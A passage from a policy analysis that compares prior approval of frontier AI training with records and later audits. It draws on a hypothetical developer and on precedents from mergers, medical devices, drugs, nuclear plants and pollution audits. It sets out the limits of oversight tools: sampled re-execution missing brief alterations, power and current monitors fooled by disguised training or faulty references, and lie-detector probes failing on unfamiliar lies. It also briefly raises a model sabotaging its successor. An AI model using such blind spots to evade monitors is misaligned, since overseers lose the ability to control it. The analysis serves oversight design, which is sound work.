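Random checks therefore suit claims about most of a run, such as how much computation it took. As with sampled access decisions, they easily miss rare events, and a short change in training can have a large effect. In one experiment, Su and colleagues changed a model's answer to a chosen input by altering 100 of 10,000 training steps. This worked for all ten inputs they tried, and the model's overall accuracy moved by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

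At $2 per chip-hour, rerunning one of Teasel's segments costs about $5,600, so 300 checks cost $1.7 million. An auditor with 1,000 chips would need five weeks. For a 95% chance of catching ten falsified segments, the auditor would have to rerun about 26,000, more than a quarter of pretraining, at a cost of $145 million. (The formula gives 30,000, because it ignores the fact that an auditor won't pick the same segment twice.)

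A better response is to choose some segments by judgement. An auditor who had read the logs would choose the data replacement in week six, the start of each round of post-training and the last steps before release. The auditor can also check every join between segments, confirming that each segment begins with exactly the weights the previous one ended with and that the last ends with the released model. Nguyen and colleagues point out that comparing hashes is enough for this, so the check takes almost no computation. As with other tamper-evident logs, Fenwick must deposit those hashes before the auditor picks any segments, and it must not be able to predict later picks from earlier ones.

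### Looking for work that nobody declared

Re-execution can test only what is in the record. To find out whether anything is missing, an auditor can account for what all the chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this method, known as compute accounting. The developer keeps a register of its chips' activities, and the auditor confirms some of the entries, partly by rerunning them. The auditor then works out whether the remaining chip-hours would have been enough for an undeclared run.

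Fenwick's register for the year might look like this, with invented figures for everything except the total and Teasel's own training:

| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Teasel's pretraining | 281 |
| Two rounds of post-training | 168 |
| Small experiments | 220 |
| Use by customers and staff | 130 |
| Repairs and idle time | 50 |
| Unexplained | 27 |
| **Total for 100,000 chips** | **876** |

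The unexplained 3% of the year's chip-hours comes to 27 million. At 30% of the chips' peak speed, that is enough for 2.9 × 10^25 operations, nearly three times the European threshold. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 operations, the auditor would have to account for all but about 1% of the chip-hours. For California's threshold of 10^26, the unexplained share could be as high as 11%. The accounts would also have to cover thousands of small experiments, which are harder to verify than one long run.

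Accounting covers only the chips the overseer knows about. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, because a developer might spread a training run over many sites. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies identify their largest customers and that chip sellers report large sales.

An overseer could also limit what some chips can do. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections within the group but only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry a model's answers to customers but not the data that chips must exchange in a large training run. If Fenwick accepted this limit for the chips that serve its customers, an auditor could exclude them from the search without reading any code. Fenwick would have to rewire those chips before using them for training again.

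### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues drew on published research and 18 expert interviews to identify six largely independent ways of verifying rules about AI. They were considering agreements between countries, so they assumed that a whole state might try to hide a violation. They considered only work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

| Layer | What it uses | Main drawback |
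|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips' own records of their activity | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, compared with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Measurements such as power use, combined with re-execution | Probably needs separate, trusted computers for the analysis |
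| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from staff | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Depends on how well the people involved can lie |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals, access to computers | Hard for anyone else to check |

They conclude that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. The three based on people need little preparation, but the three based on hardware can probably be evaded until researchers solve a long list of problems. Having the layers based on people ready first suits a domestic overseer, because a government can protect a whistleblower at Fenwick, or question its engineers under oath, far more easily than it can do either in a rival country.

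A network tap copies the data passing between chips. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange gradients, so the pattern and content of this traffic should match the declared work. Engineers can fit some types of tap to existing data centres. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines taps with re-execution on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also mentions a test site run by another company, Lucid Computing, where a government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Amodo builds such equipment, and its account includes no results.

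### What electricity use can show

A power meter on the supply line has the advantage that its readings don't pass through any chip or software the developer controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (October 2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham worked out how much hidden computation such readings could rule out. This is difficult because the same amount of energy can correspond to very different numbers of operations. They found that one operation on an Nvidia A100 chip could take anywhere from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the number format and partly on the data.

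They expressed the result as the largest amount of hidden work that a meter can't exclude, as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the format of the declared work:

| What the overseer knows | Hidden work that remains possible |
|---|---|
| Power use and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Also how much energy the declared work should take, from re-execution at a known chip speed | 0.34 |
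| Also that any hidden work resembles two types of AI computation they measured | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip was active throughout | 0.059 |

The first figure exceeds 1 because hidden work might use a faster number format. That figure is a theoretical maximum, but in a practical test, a run with hidden work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity used no more energy than an honest run. The lower figures depend on assumptions, including about how closely the auditor's hardware matches the developer's. They also require the overseer to know the chip's speed, and no method for establishing it independently is ready for use. Without knowing the speed, re-execution leaves the limit on hidden work at about 1.

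If the lowest figure applied to all of Fenwick's chips, which nobody has tested, hidden work could still reach 1.8 × 10^26 operations in a year, about half of what Teasel took.

Electrical measurements are better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the supply of one H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A statistical model learned the patterns of three declared activities: reading prompts, generating text and standing idle. It then had to flag anything else, without having seen any examples of model training.

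It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The test is weak evidence about false alarms on a busy chip, because the chip was idle for all but half an hour of those 8.8 hours. At the measured false alarm rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. An overseer would therefore have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run should cause.

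The method also needs an accurate recording of every declared activity. A recording from a single day poorly represented the same work on other days. An incomplete reference sometimes made the monitor raise the alarm almost constantly, which revealed the fault. With another faulty reference, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and gave no sign of a problem. Kimpson recommends regularly running known training that is hard to tell from the declared work, to confirm that the alarm works.

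The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, and all the declared work was ordinary use. Its results are therefore most useful for overseeing chips that should never train anything. Most of Fenwick's chips, however, spend half the year training Teasel, and Kimpson didn't test whether the monitor could tell one training run from another.

### What waiting costs

The largest cost of prior approval is probably delay. The American order of June 2026 allows the government up to 30 days with a model before its early release, so 30 days is a reasonable assumption for the length of a review before training. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, or $4.1 billion per 30 days. Only part of that hardware would have to wait. If the delayed run needed a tenth of it, OpenAI would lose about $410 million if the chips sat idle, or $82 million if it used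 them for other work worth four-fifths as much.

For Fenwick, 30 idle days would cost $144 million, a fifth of what it planned to spend on training Teasel. If it had other work of the same relative value to run during those days, the loss would fall to $29 million. The lower figure is more realistic for a company with a queue of experiments than for one that has rented a data centre for a single purpose.

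Some of the review could take place while Fenwick is still preparing. In Erben and colleagues' timeline, a developer settles its final configuration at most two weeks before training. If the review began then, Fenwick would still have to wait about 16 days, with idle chips costing $77 million. During a review before release, the chips could move on to the next model, but Fenwick would lose a month of sales and perhaps its lead over a rival, which could matter more than the hardware.

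Reviewers are cheap by comparison. At an assumed $200 an hour, ten specialists who each spend 160 hours on Teasel's safety case cost $320,000, which is what Fenwick's data centre costs every 96 minutes. Doubling the team would save money overall if it shortened the wait by only two hours, provided the government could find ten more qualified people.

### What an audit costs

An audit doesn't delay the work, but someone has to store the records, provide access to them, examine them and pay for the reruns. Su and colleagues measured the trade-off between storage and computing. For a training job of a million steps, saving evidence at every step took 90.6 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes), while saving it every 2,000 steps took about 46 gibibytes.

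Teasel's checkpoints would be far bigger. At 12 bytes per weight, each would fill 12 terabytes, and keeping one for each of the 100,000 segments would require 1.2 million terabytes. Saving only every twentieth checkpoint would reduce this to 60,000 terabytes, but each rerun would be 20 times as long, and 300 reruns would cost $34 million instead of $1.7 million. Fenwick could also delete most checkpoints soon after the auditor made a selection. Nguyen and colleagues cut their storage by a factor of 5 to 17 this way.

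The design of the audit affects the cost even more. Su and colleagues had five separate examiners rerun 5% of the training, which added 14.3% to computing costs. The same percentage of Teasel's pretraining would be $80 million. Nguyen and colleagues' full procedure costs 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as retraining the model, mainly because the examiner first trains a complete model for comparison. For Teasel that would be at least $840 million, which rules out the full procedure.

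Auditors who want to know how a model behaves need other resources. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured success at three auditing tasks while varying three of these resources: how much of a model's inner workings auditors could see, how many of its responses they could collect, and how large a detection program they could train.

- **Measuring bias.** The auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups. More responses and a larger detection program helped most, and a view of the model's internal workings added little.
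- **Spotting substituted answers.** The auditor had to tell whether a developer had passed off a response to one input as the response to another. With only the model's final answers, the auditor did no better than chance, however many there were. Access to internal layers made the difference.
- **Detecting lies.** Four language models gave true and false answers. With 100 examples and a view of one internal layer, the detector scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 examples and no internal view it scored 0.90. Further layers added very little for most of the models.

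Fenwick and an auditor could use these results to negotiate access. Fenwick might show one layer instead of the whole model, or provide more examples if it refuses to show any. But the lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that weren't in their training data, with an average score of 0.67 compared with 0.99 on familiar kinds, and more data sometimes made this worse. The paper also covers only the resources needed to study a finished model, which takes a tiny amount of computing compared with rerunning a frontier model's training.

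Staff would be a modest expense here too. Ten full-time auditors at Fenwick would cost about $4 million a year at the same assumed rate, less than the data centre costs per day.

| Cost to Fenwick or its overseer | Approval before training, with a 30-day wait | Records and a later audit |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $144 million if the chips are idle, $29 million with other work | $1.7 million for 300 random checks, $145 million to catch ten falsified segments |
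| Staff | $320,000 for each review | $4 million a year for ten auditors |
| Storage | Small | Up to 1.2 million terabytes |
| Main trade secrets exposed | Plans and forecasts, before rivals know of them | Weights, code, data and logs |

On these figures, a basic audit costs much less than a 30-day wait for approval. The comparison changes if the auditor has to find brief alterations, or if the review takes only a few days. An approval regime that also checked whether developers kept to their plans would incur the costs of both the wait and the audit.

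### Trade secrets

A declaration discloses relatively little, but it does so when the information is most valuable. If Fenwick's data sources and model design leaked in February, a rival could copy them before Teasel was finished. By November the design may be out of date, but an auditor who reruns the training needs the actual weights, code and data. Su and colleagues propose no way to protect the data during an audit. Goyal and colleagues add that people have reconstructed training data and copied a model's abilities using only ordinary customer access.

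Fenwick can reduce the danger by having auditors work on its premises, as embedded evaluators do. The reruns could take place there on a small cluster that both sides have inspected. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious solution, which is to seal a second processor in a tamper-proof case with each AI chip. Together these processors could certify that Fenwick had trained Teasel with less than a certain amount of compute, without disclosing the exact figure or anything about the method. They would serve both regimes, since they could also block a run that lacked a licence. But this is still a proposal, and its designers expect early versions to compromise on security.

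### Whether AI reviewers would make oversight cheaper

AI already does much of the reading in audits, including searching Anthropic's millions of flagged transcripts. It also helps people develop the checks. Kimpson and colleagues used language models to write the code for their power measurements, and Nguyen and colleagues used Claude for parts of their experiments and analysis.

AI may help prior approval more than it helps audits, because the main drawback of prior approval is delay. If AI reviewers shortened a 30-day review to ten days, Fenwick's loss from idle chips would fall from $144 million to $48 million. This assumes that reading is the slow part, and the savings would be much smaller if the reviewers were waiting for test results or for Fenwick's answers. In an audit, AI can reduce the work of searching logs and choosing segments to rerun, but each rerun still takes about 2,800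 chip-hours.

AI might also ease the conflict over secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could examine a model and report only its conclusion, though they say this would require favourable developments in the technology. The main difficulty is trust, because the best reviewers are likely to be models from the companies under review, and a model may share the blind spots of the one it examines. An overseer could use models from several companies and test them with planted faults, as in a search of transcripts. But the lie detectors' failures suggest that a reviewer that does well on familiar problems may still fail on new ones.

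Developers can use AI as well. If Fenwick's agents can produce a 5,000-page safety case overnight, the overseer may need AI reviewers just to keep the wait at 30 days.

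## Evidence from fields that require notice or approval first

The cost of a 30-day wait is easy to estimate, but the benefit to a government is harder to judge because no frontier developer has yet needed approval for a training run. Other industries have had notice or approval rules for decades. Some of these rules changed abruptly or differed between countries, so researchers can compare what companies did with and without them.

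### Mergers that companies no longer had to announce

When two rivals merge, their customers lose an alternative and may pay more or get worse service. American law has long let the government challenge such mergers, but before 1976 companies didn't have to announce them. Some merged quietly and combined their operations as fast as they could, and these deals became known as "midnight mergers". Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, describes how El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in one market. The government's challenge lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times.

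Regulators compare undoing a completed merger to unscrambling an egg. The merged company may have closed offices, dismissed staff and shared the secrets of both firms, so there may be no second firm left to restore. It also keeps its profits while the case continues, which gives it a reason to delay. If the case comes before the merger, a court only has to order the two companies to stay separate.

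The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 made companies notify the government of large mergers and wait an initial period of up to 30 days before completing them. It did not change which mergers were legal. In 2001 Congress raised the size threshold for notification from roughly $10–15 million to $50 million, and notifications fell by 70%.

Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used this change to study the effect of notification. He compared the newly exempt mergers with larger ones that companies still had to report, and mergers between competitors with other mergers. Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply among those deals alone, whereas a general boom would have raised all the groups together. Companies were attempting mergers they would previously have avoided. According to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation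 under weakened antitrust laws* (2019), the change led to the consolidation of more than $50 billion of US output in ten years.

The government stopped only about 13 mergers a year before the change and nine a year afterwards, out of roughly 3,200. An AI overseer that almost never refused a plan might likewise have a large effect, because developers would not submit plans they expected it to refuse.

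Stapp accepts that notification affected the number of mergers but objects that the study doesn't show harm. The study's industry categories are often at least ten times as broad as the markets in which companies compete, so some of the "competitors" may not have competed with each other.

A later study, Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger*, measured harm directly. It examined about 4,000 changes of ownership among American dialysis clinics between 1996 and 2017, only about half of which companies had to report. The public insurer Medicare sets most prices, so clinics compete on quality. When a reportable purchase would have left patients with very little local choice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made the buyer give up the clinic in nearly 90% of cases, but it almost never did so for equivalent exempt purchases. After exempt purchases that greatly reduced competition, patients'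 survival rate fell by two percentage points from 86%, and their hospitalisation rate rose by four points from 64%. Wollmann estimates that requiring companies to report every purchase would have brought $2.1 billion in benefits for $10 million in government costs, excluding companies' own filing costs.

Hospitals provide contrary evidence. *In the Shadow of Antitrust Enforcement* (Brand, Garmon and Rosenbaum, 2023) examines 558 hospital mergers. The mergers raised prices by about 5% on average, with no sign that unreported ones raised them more. One explanation from the researchers, two of whom worked at the FTC, is that insurers told the authorities about worrying mergers anyway. Prices also rose more than average after the mergers that officials had investigated most closely, so officials had apparently picked out the right cases but let them proceed.

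The two results are consistent if notice matters most when the overseer wouldn't otherwise hear of the event. A hospital merger makes the local news, unlike the purchase of a $4 million clinic. Teasel's public launch would resemble the merger, and the team's first use of an early version in July would resemble the clinic purchase. This favours notification of training and internal use over notification of public releases.

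Exemption also seems to make companies more secretive. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann found that after 2001, deals with undisclosed prices rose by nearly 50% relative to deals with published prices. A published price could alert the authorities to a deal they would otherwise have missed. For the same reason, a developer just below a compute threshold might publish less about its training.

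However, merger notification is backed by a power to block the merger. The 2024 American reporting proposal would have given officials Fenwick's plans but no power to stop them, so it would probably have deterred much less.

### Stents in Europe and the United States

Merger officials can predict roughly what a merger will do to competition. Officials who approve medical devices often know much less about a new product, and they have to decide how much testing to require while patients wait. Coronary stents, small tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery, offer a good comparison because companies sold them under different rules in Europe and the United States. In Europe, private certifiers checked that a stent was safe. The American regulator, the FDA, also required proof that it worked, which often meant a large randomised trial.

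In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) studied the European and American stent markets from 2004 to 2013. European doctors could choose among 39 stents on average and American doctors among 11, and stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. But 85% of the FDA-approved stents had been through a published trial, compared with 20% of those sold only in Europe, and the FDA trials had nearly five times as many patients.

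To test whether the extra evidence was useful, the study looked at how European doctors used stents while American trials of some of them were still under way. Use of the stents in those trials became steadier and rose on average. Other stents showed neither trend, although doctors had been about equally unsure of both groups at the start. Doctors seem to have learned from the trials but to have learned almost nothing from everyday use, because nobody systematically linked each stent to what later happened to the patient.

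Grennan and Town then used an economic model to weigh this information against the delay and expense. They estimated that Europe would have done best with 16 or 17 more months of trials, and that American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best one. Europe's potential gain from longer trials fell by more than half once they accounted for what its doctors were already learning from American trials, so one country's testing can partly serve another.

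The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The lower figure in each range in the table allows for companies that give up on a stent because trials cost too much.

| Assumption | Best length of extra trials in Europe | Gain to patients and producers |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 16–17 months | 3.9–6.3% |
| Trials cost twice as much | 7–17 months | 2.4–6.3% |
| Half as much uncertainty about new stents | 0–1 month | 0–0.1% |
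| Twice as much uncertainty | 18–19 months | 10.2–13.1% |
| Trials a fifth as informative | 0–1 month | 0–0.1% |
| Trials five times as informative | 9–11 months | 12.6–14.5% |

Uncertainty about frontier models is high, which favours testing them before use. But waiting for poor tests gains almost nothing, and very good tests shorten the best wait because they reduce the uncertainty sooner. An overseer with 30 days to examine Teasel might therefore benefit more from better tests than from another 30 days.

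The model also gives a reason to act later. If doctors could learn as much from everyday use as from trials, at no extra cost, Europe would need no additional trials, and the total gain could reach 18%. That would require a system for collecting results, which Europe didn't have.

Both regions required evidence of safety, so the comparison can't show what would happen without any safety review. Unlike a bad stent, which harms the patient who receives it, a stolen AI model could harm people who have never used it.

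Recall counts alone would not show how well prior approval works. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reports that devices approved first in Europe had a higher risk of later safety alerts and recalls. Yet Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) found that American devices given the stricter review had 2.7 times the recall rate of those given the lighter one. The most likely reason is that the FDA reserves the stricter review for the riskiest devices. AI models that needed approval would probably also have more incidents than those that didn't, even if approval worked well.

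### What faster drug review did

Approval can become safer or more dangerous depending on how quickly the agency has to decide. Before 1992 the FDA had no deadlines for reviewing new drugs, and patients' groups and companies complained about the wait. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the agency charge companies and hire more reviewers. In return, it had to decide on most drugs within 12 months, later ten, and on urgent ones within six. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues found in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that approval times fell from 24.2 to 14.2 months between 1991 and 2002, and they credited the law with about two-thirds of the drop.

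Approvals then began to bunch just before the deadlines. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) reports that an urgent drug still under review was eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of later receiving a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind, were 3.27 times those of other drugs, and the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. Odds exaggerate the difference in probability a little. If 5% of other drugs received a new warning, about 15% of the drugs approved just before a deadline would.

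The finding is disputed. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, corrected what they described as clear errors in the data, added other possible explanations, and found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, and the agency had a stake in the answer, but Carpenter had already had to correct an earlier version of the study. The revised figures in Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm* are 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs against 11, so reclassifying a few could change the result considerably.

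Deadlines that no law imposed provide better evidence that haste matters. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia issued 18.6% of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also surged at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these rushes had more harmful effects, including deaths, though the December drugs were no more novel or complex than the rest. Cohen and colleagues think officials were trying to finish pending work before these dates.

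Even so, faster review may have saved lives overall. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that quicker access to drugs under the 1992 law saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years and led to the loss of at most 56,000. The estimated loss counts only drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, so it omits harm from drugs that stayed on sale. The gain would still exceed the loss if the true loss were three times as high.

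These findings are compatible because the law both added reviewers and set deadlines. Extra reviewers can shorten a review without making it worse, but reviewers facing a fixed date are tempted to finish before they have settled their doubts. An AI overseer would therefore want enough staff to keep the usual wait short and a right to extend it in hard cases. Otherwise, if three developers submitted models in the same month, each would get a third of the reviewers' attention.

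Cohen and colleagues suggest that drugs approved during an agency's busy periods get a second review before final approval. An AI overseer could do the same for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, perhaps by first allowing only a few customers to use it. For published weights, the second review would have to come before publication.

### Building to an approved design at Vogtle

Approving Teasel in February is more like approving a nuclear plant than a drug. Drug reviewers judge a product that already exists, while nuclear regulators approve a plan for a plant that will take years to build.

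Under the older American procedure, a company needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. It could start building before it had finished the design, but it risked spending billions of dollars on a plant it could not operate. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never produced power commercially, after years of argument over evacuation plans. In 1989 the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, created a combined licence that covers both steps. The company builds to a detailed design, which the NRC may have certified already, and the licence lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass. The company may operate the plant only after the NRC confirms that it meets all the criteria in the licence.

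Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were the first completed under such a licence. *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, a presentation by Roberts, the manager responsible for the acceptance tests, puts the number of criteria for the first reactor, Unit 3, at 875 when the NRC issued the licence in February 2012. Later changes reduced this to 398. Unit 3 began commercial operation in July 2023, about seven years late. The two reactors cost more than $30 billion, against an original estimate of about $14 billion.

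After the NRC approved the design, the company still needed permission to change it. The NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned Report* presentation counts 195 requests to amend the licence, or about one every three weeks, along with nine exemptions and 18 approvals of alternatives to engineering codes. Some of the changes were important. In 2012, inspectors found that steel reinforcement in Unit 3's foundation didn't match the approved design, and the company needed an amendment before it could pour the concrete. The company also needed approval for trivial changes, including both an exemption and an amendment to correct editorial errors in the certified part of the design.

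The amendments were probably cheap to review. The NRC charged a little under $300 an hour in those years. Assuming each request took its staff 500 hours, all 195 would have cost about $29 million, a thousandth of the price of the plant. Delay could cost far more, because interest at 5% on $30 billion is about $4 million a day. A single amendment that held up a nearly finished plant for a week would have cost as much as all the reviews. To limit such delays, the company could, under the licence, go ahead with a proposed change at its own risk while the amendment was pending, provided the NRC didn't object.

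Vogtle can't show whether the combined licence slowed construction or sped it up. Nobody built similar reactors under the older procedure at the same time, and the project had other serious problems, including the bankruptcy of its main contractor, Westinghouse, in 2017. Many American reactors built under the older procedure had also run far over budget.

An approved design still needs inspection. NRC staff spent 34,400 hours directly inspecting Unit 3. The NRC (2021) reported apparent violations there in the separation of electrical cables, which keeps one fault from disabling both a safety system and its backup. It gave one violation a preliminary rating of low to moderate safety significance. Unit 4, the second unit built to the same design, needed only 19,100 hours. An AI overseer would save less inspection time through repetition, because developers seldom train the same model twice.

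The older nuclear procedure, with a second decision at the end, suits AI better for now than a combined licence, although it leaves the developer less certain that it will be able to sell what it has built. A combined licence would appeal to Fenwick because it would know in February which tests Teasel had to pass in September. But while a reactor's designers can say beforehand what a safe reactor must do, Teasel might pass every test on the February list and still show a dangerous skill that nobody had thought to test for.

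### Whether AI could have its own FDA

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued in *Safe before sale* (2023) that governments should adapt the FDA's approach to the most capable AI models. Developers would have to prove to a regulator that a model was safe before they sold it. The regulator would examine the evidence itself, before and after release, and draw part of its budget from compulsory industry fees. Mark and Scher also see the FDA as an example for AI oversight because it deals with a company at every stage of development, which should leave fewer surprises after approval.

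The FDA regulates drugs well before they go on sale. A company that wants to give a new drug to people for the first time must file its plans with the agency and wait 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial. For Teasel, the nearest equivalent to that first trial may be its first use inside Fenwick, when it starts to act on real systems.

Daniel Carpenter, who led the study of drug deadlines, and Carson Ezell compare drug and AI regulation in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends on experiments the company must carry out. This requirement produces evidence that companies might not otherwise pay for and makes them abandon weak products. About 90% of the drugs that enter human trials are never approved, according to figures cited by Cohen and colleagues.

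Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless doubt that a simple copy of the FDA would suit frontier AI. The product is hard to define, nobody can list all the possible harms, and harm may spread far beyond the user. Several companies may also share responsibility for one system. Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could reduce some of these difficulties.

Approval works only if the regulator and the company agree on what counts as success. A drug trial compares patients who receive the drug with similar patients who don't, on an outcome chosen in advance. Even these trials miss a good deal. *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions* covers 560 new drugs, and the FDA took safety action on 130 of them after approval. Fenwick can measure how many simulated networks Teasel breaks into, but it has no comparable test of whether Teasel would sabotage its successor.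 Approval is therefore a more practical safeguard against cyberattacks or theft of the weights than against loss of control.

The product also has to stay much the same after approval. A pill made in October has the same ingredients as one made in March, but Fenwick could update Teasel every week, and its customers could connect the model to tools that no tester had tried. An approval that covered one set of weights would be out of date within weeks unless it also set limits on later changes, as some device approvals do.

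Finally, the agency needs people who can understand the evidence. The FDA's drug centre had 2,395 employees in 2005, according to Carpenter and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues put its workload at 100 to 150 new drug applications a year, some of which run to 100,000 pages. That is about 19 employees per application, though many of them did other work. An AI agency would have far fewer applications, so it could be much smaller.

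### Capture and the advantage of incumbents

An agency that depends on an industry for information, staff or money may come to serve that industry, which economists call regulatory capture. Critics of the 1992 drug law made this charge, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that by 2008 company fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs. The Ada Lovelace Institute hopes that fees would make an AI regulator more independent, because it would rely less on politicians for its budget. Both effects are plausible. A company pays the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, which removes the most direct incentive to approve it, but the industry also helps negotiate the review deadlines attached to the fees.

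The studies of drug safety don't prove capture, because hurried officials can make mistakes without favouring anyone. Merger control offers some evidence against capture. The FTC regularly made dialysis companies give up clinics when it knew about a purchase in time. According to Brand and colleagues, it also stopped seven of the nine hospital mergers it challenged between 2008 and 2016. But an agency that chooses its cases can win most of them while avoiding difficult ones. The price rises after closely investigated hospital mergers suggest that some harmful deals got through.

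Established companies can also benefit without influencing anyone, because testing costs keep competitors out. Grennan and Town assume that a stent trial costs $1.6 million a month. In their model, with an extra year of trials, 76 new stents would enter the European market over ten years if the cost deterred no companies, but only 32 would if companies dropped stents that were no longer profitable. Existing producers gained because their competitors were delayed. According to a summary from the Mercatus Center, drug companies are similarly less likely to develop treatments for diseases where FDA review takes longer.

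Prior notice had the opposite effect in merger control, where large companies used the exemption to buy their rivals. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, a later study of the 2001 change, also associates the change with a shift towards deals within the same industry and by repeat buyers. Having to produce expensive evidence is hardest on newcomers, but notification costs little and is required of companies that are already big.

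If an AI safety case costs $5 million to prepare, whatever the size of the model, it would add about half a per cent to the roughly $900 million Fenwick spent on training Teasel. At the same prices, a company would spend about $19 million to train a model with 10^25 operations, the European threshold, so the safety case would add about a quarter to its training costs. A higher threshold would exempt this smaller company, but the dialysis clinics were also exempt from reporting because of their size.

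## Evidence from fields that rely on monitoring and records

An audit regime depends on records that the company makes and may have reason to falsify. Governments have long relied on such records to control pollution, accidents at work and the side effects of drugs. Researchers have tested some of these systems in randomised experiments, which would be hard to do with merger control or drug approval.

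### Auditors who depend on their clients

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years and can ban those that file false reports. No audit firm may keep a client for more than three years in a row.

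In practice, a factory could buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300. The average price was well below the cost of taking the measurements, so auditors evidently often didn't take them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that put about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, under new audit rules for two years.

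| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about $480 | A central fund, about $900 |
| Who checked the auditor's readings | Hardly anyone | Engineers from independent colleges, who repeated 20% of them without notice |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, $1,050 for the more accurate half of auditors and $700 for the least accurate quarter |
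| Auditors' soot and dust readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' soot and dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for soot and dust, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The reform reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

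The factories then polluted less, with average readings falling by 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical spread in readings) compared with the other factories. The dirtiest factories made most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Capping the readings of a few extreme polluters reduces the estimated fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Accurate reports probably mattered because the regulator was willing to act on reports of high pollution. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories.

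Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when they began paying for accuracy, which suggests that the payments helped.

Like the ordinary factories, AI developers choose their own auditors. Even under the FRONTIER Act, the company would hire the auditor, who would have reason to be lenient in the hope of being hired again. METR's unpaid investigators at OpenAI admitted to a similar worry. Gujarat's experience suggests that licensing auditors and limiting how long they keep a client aren't enough. A government could instead assign auditors to developers, pay them from a levy on the industry and send a second team to repeat some of their work.

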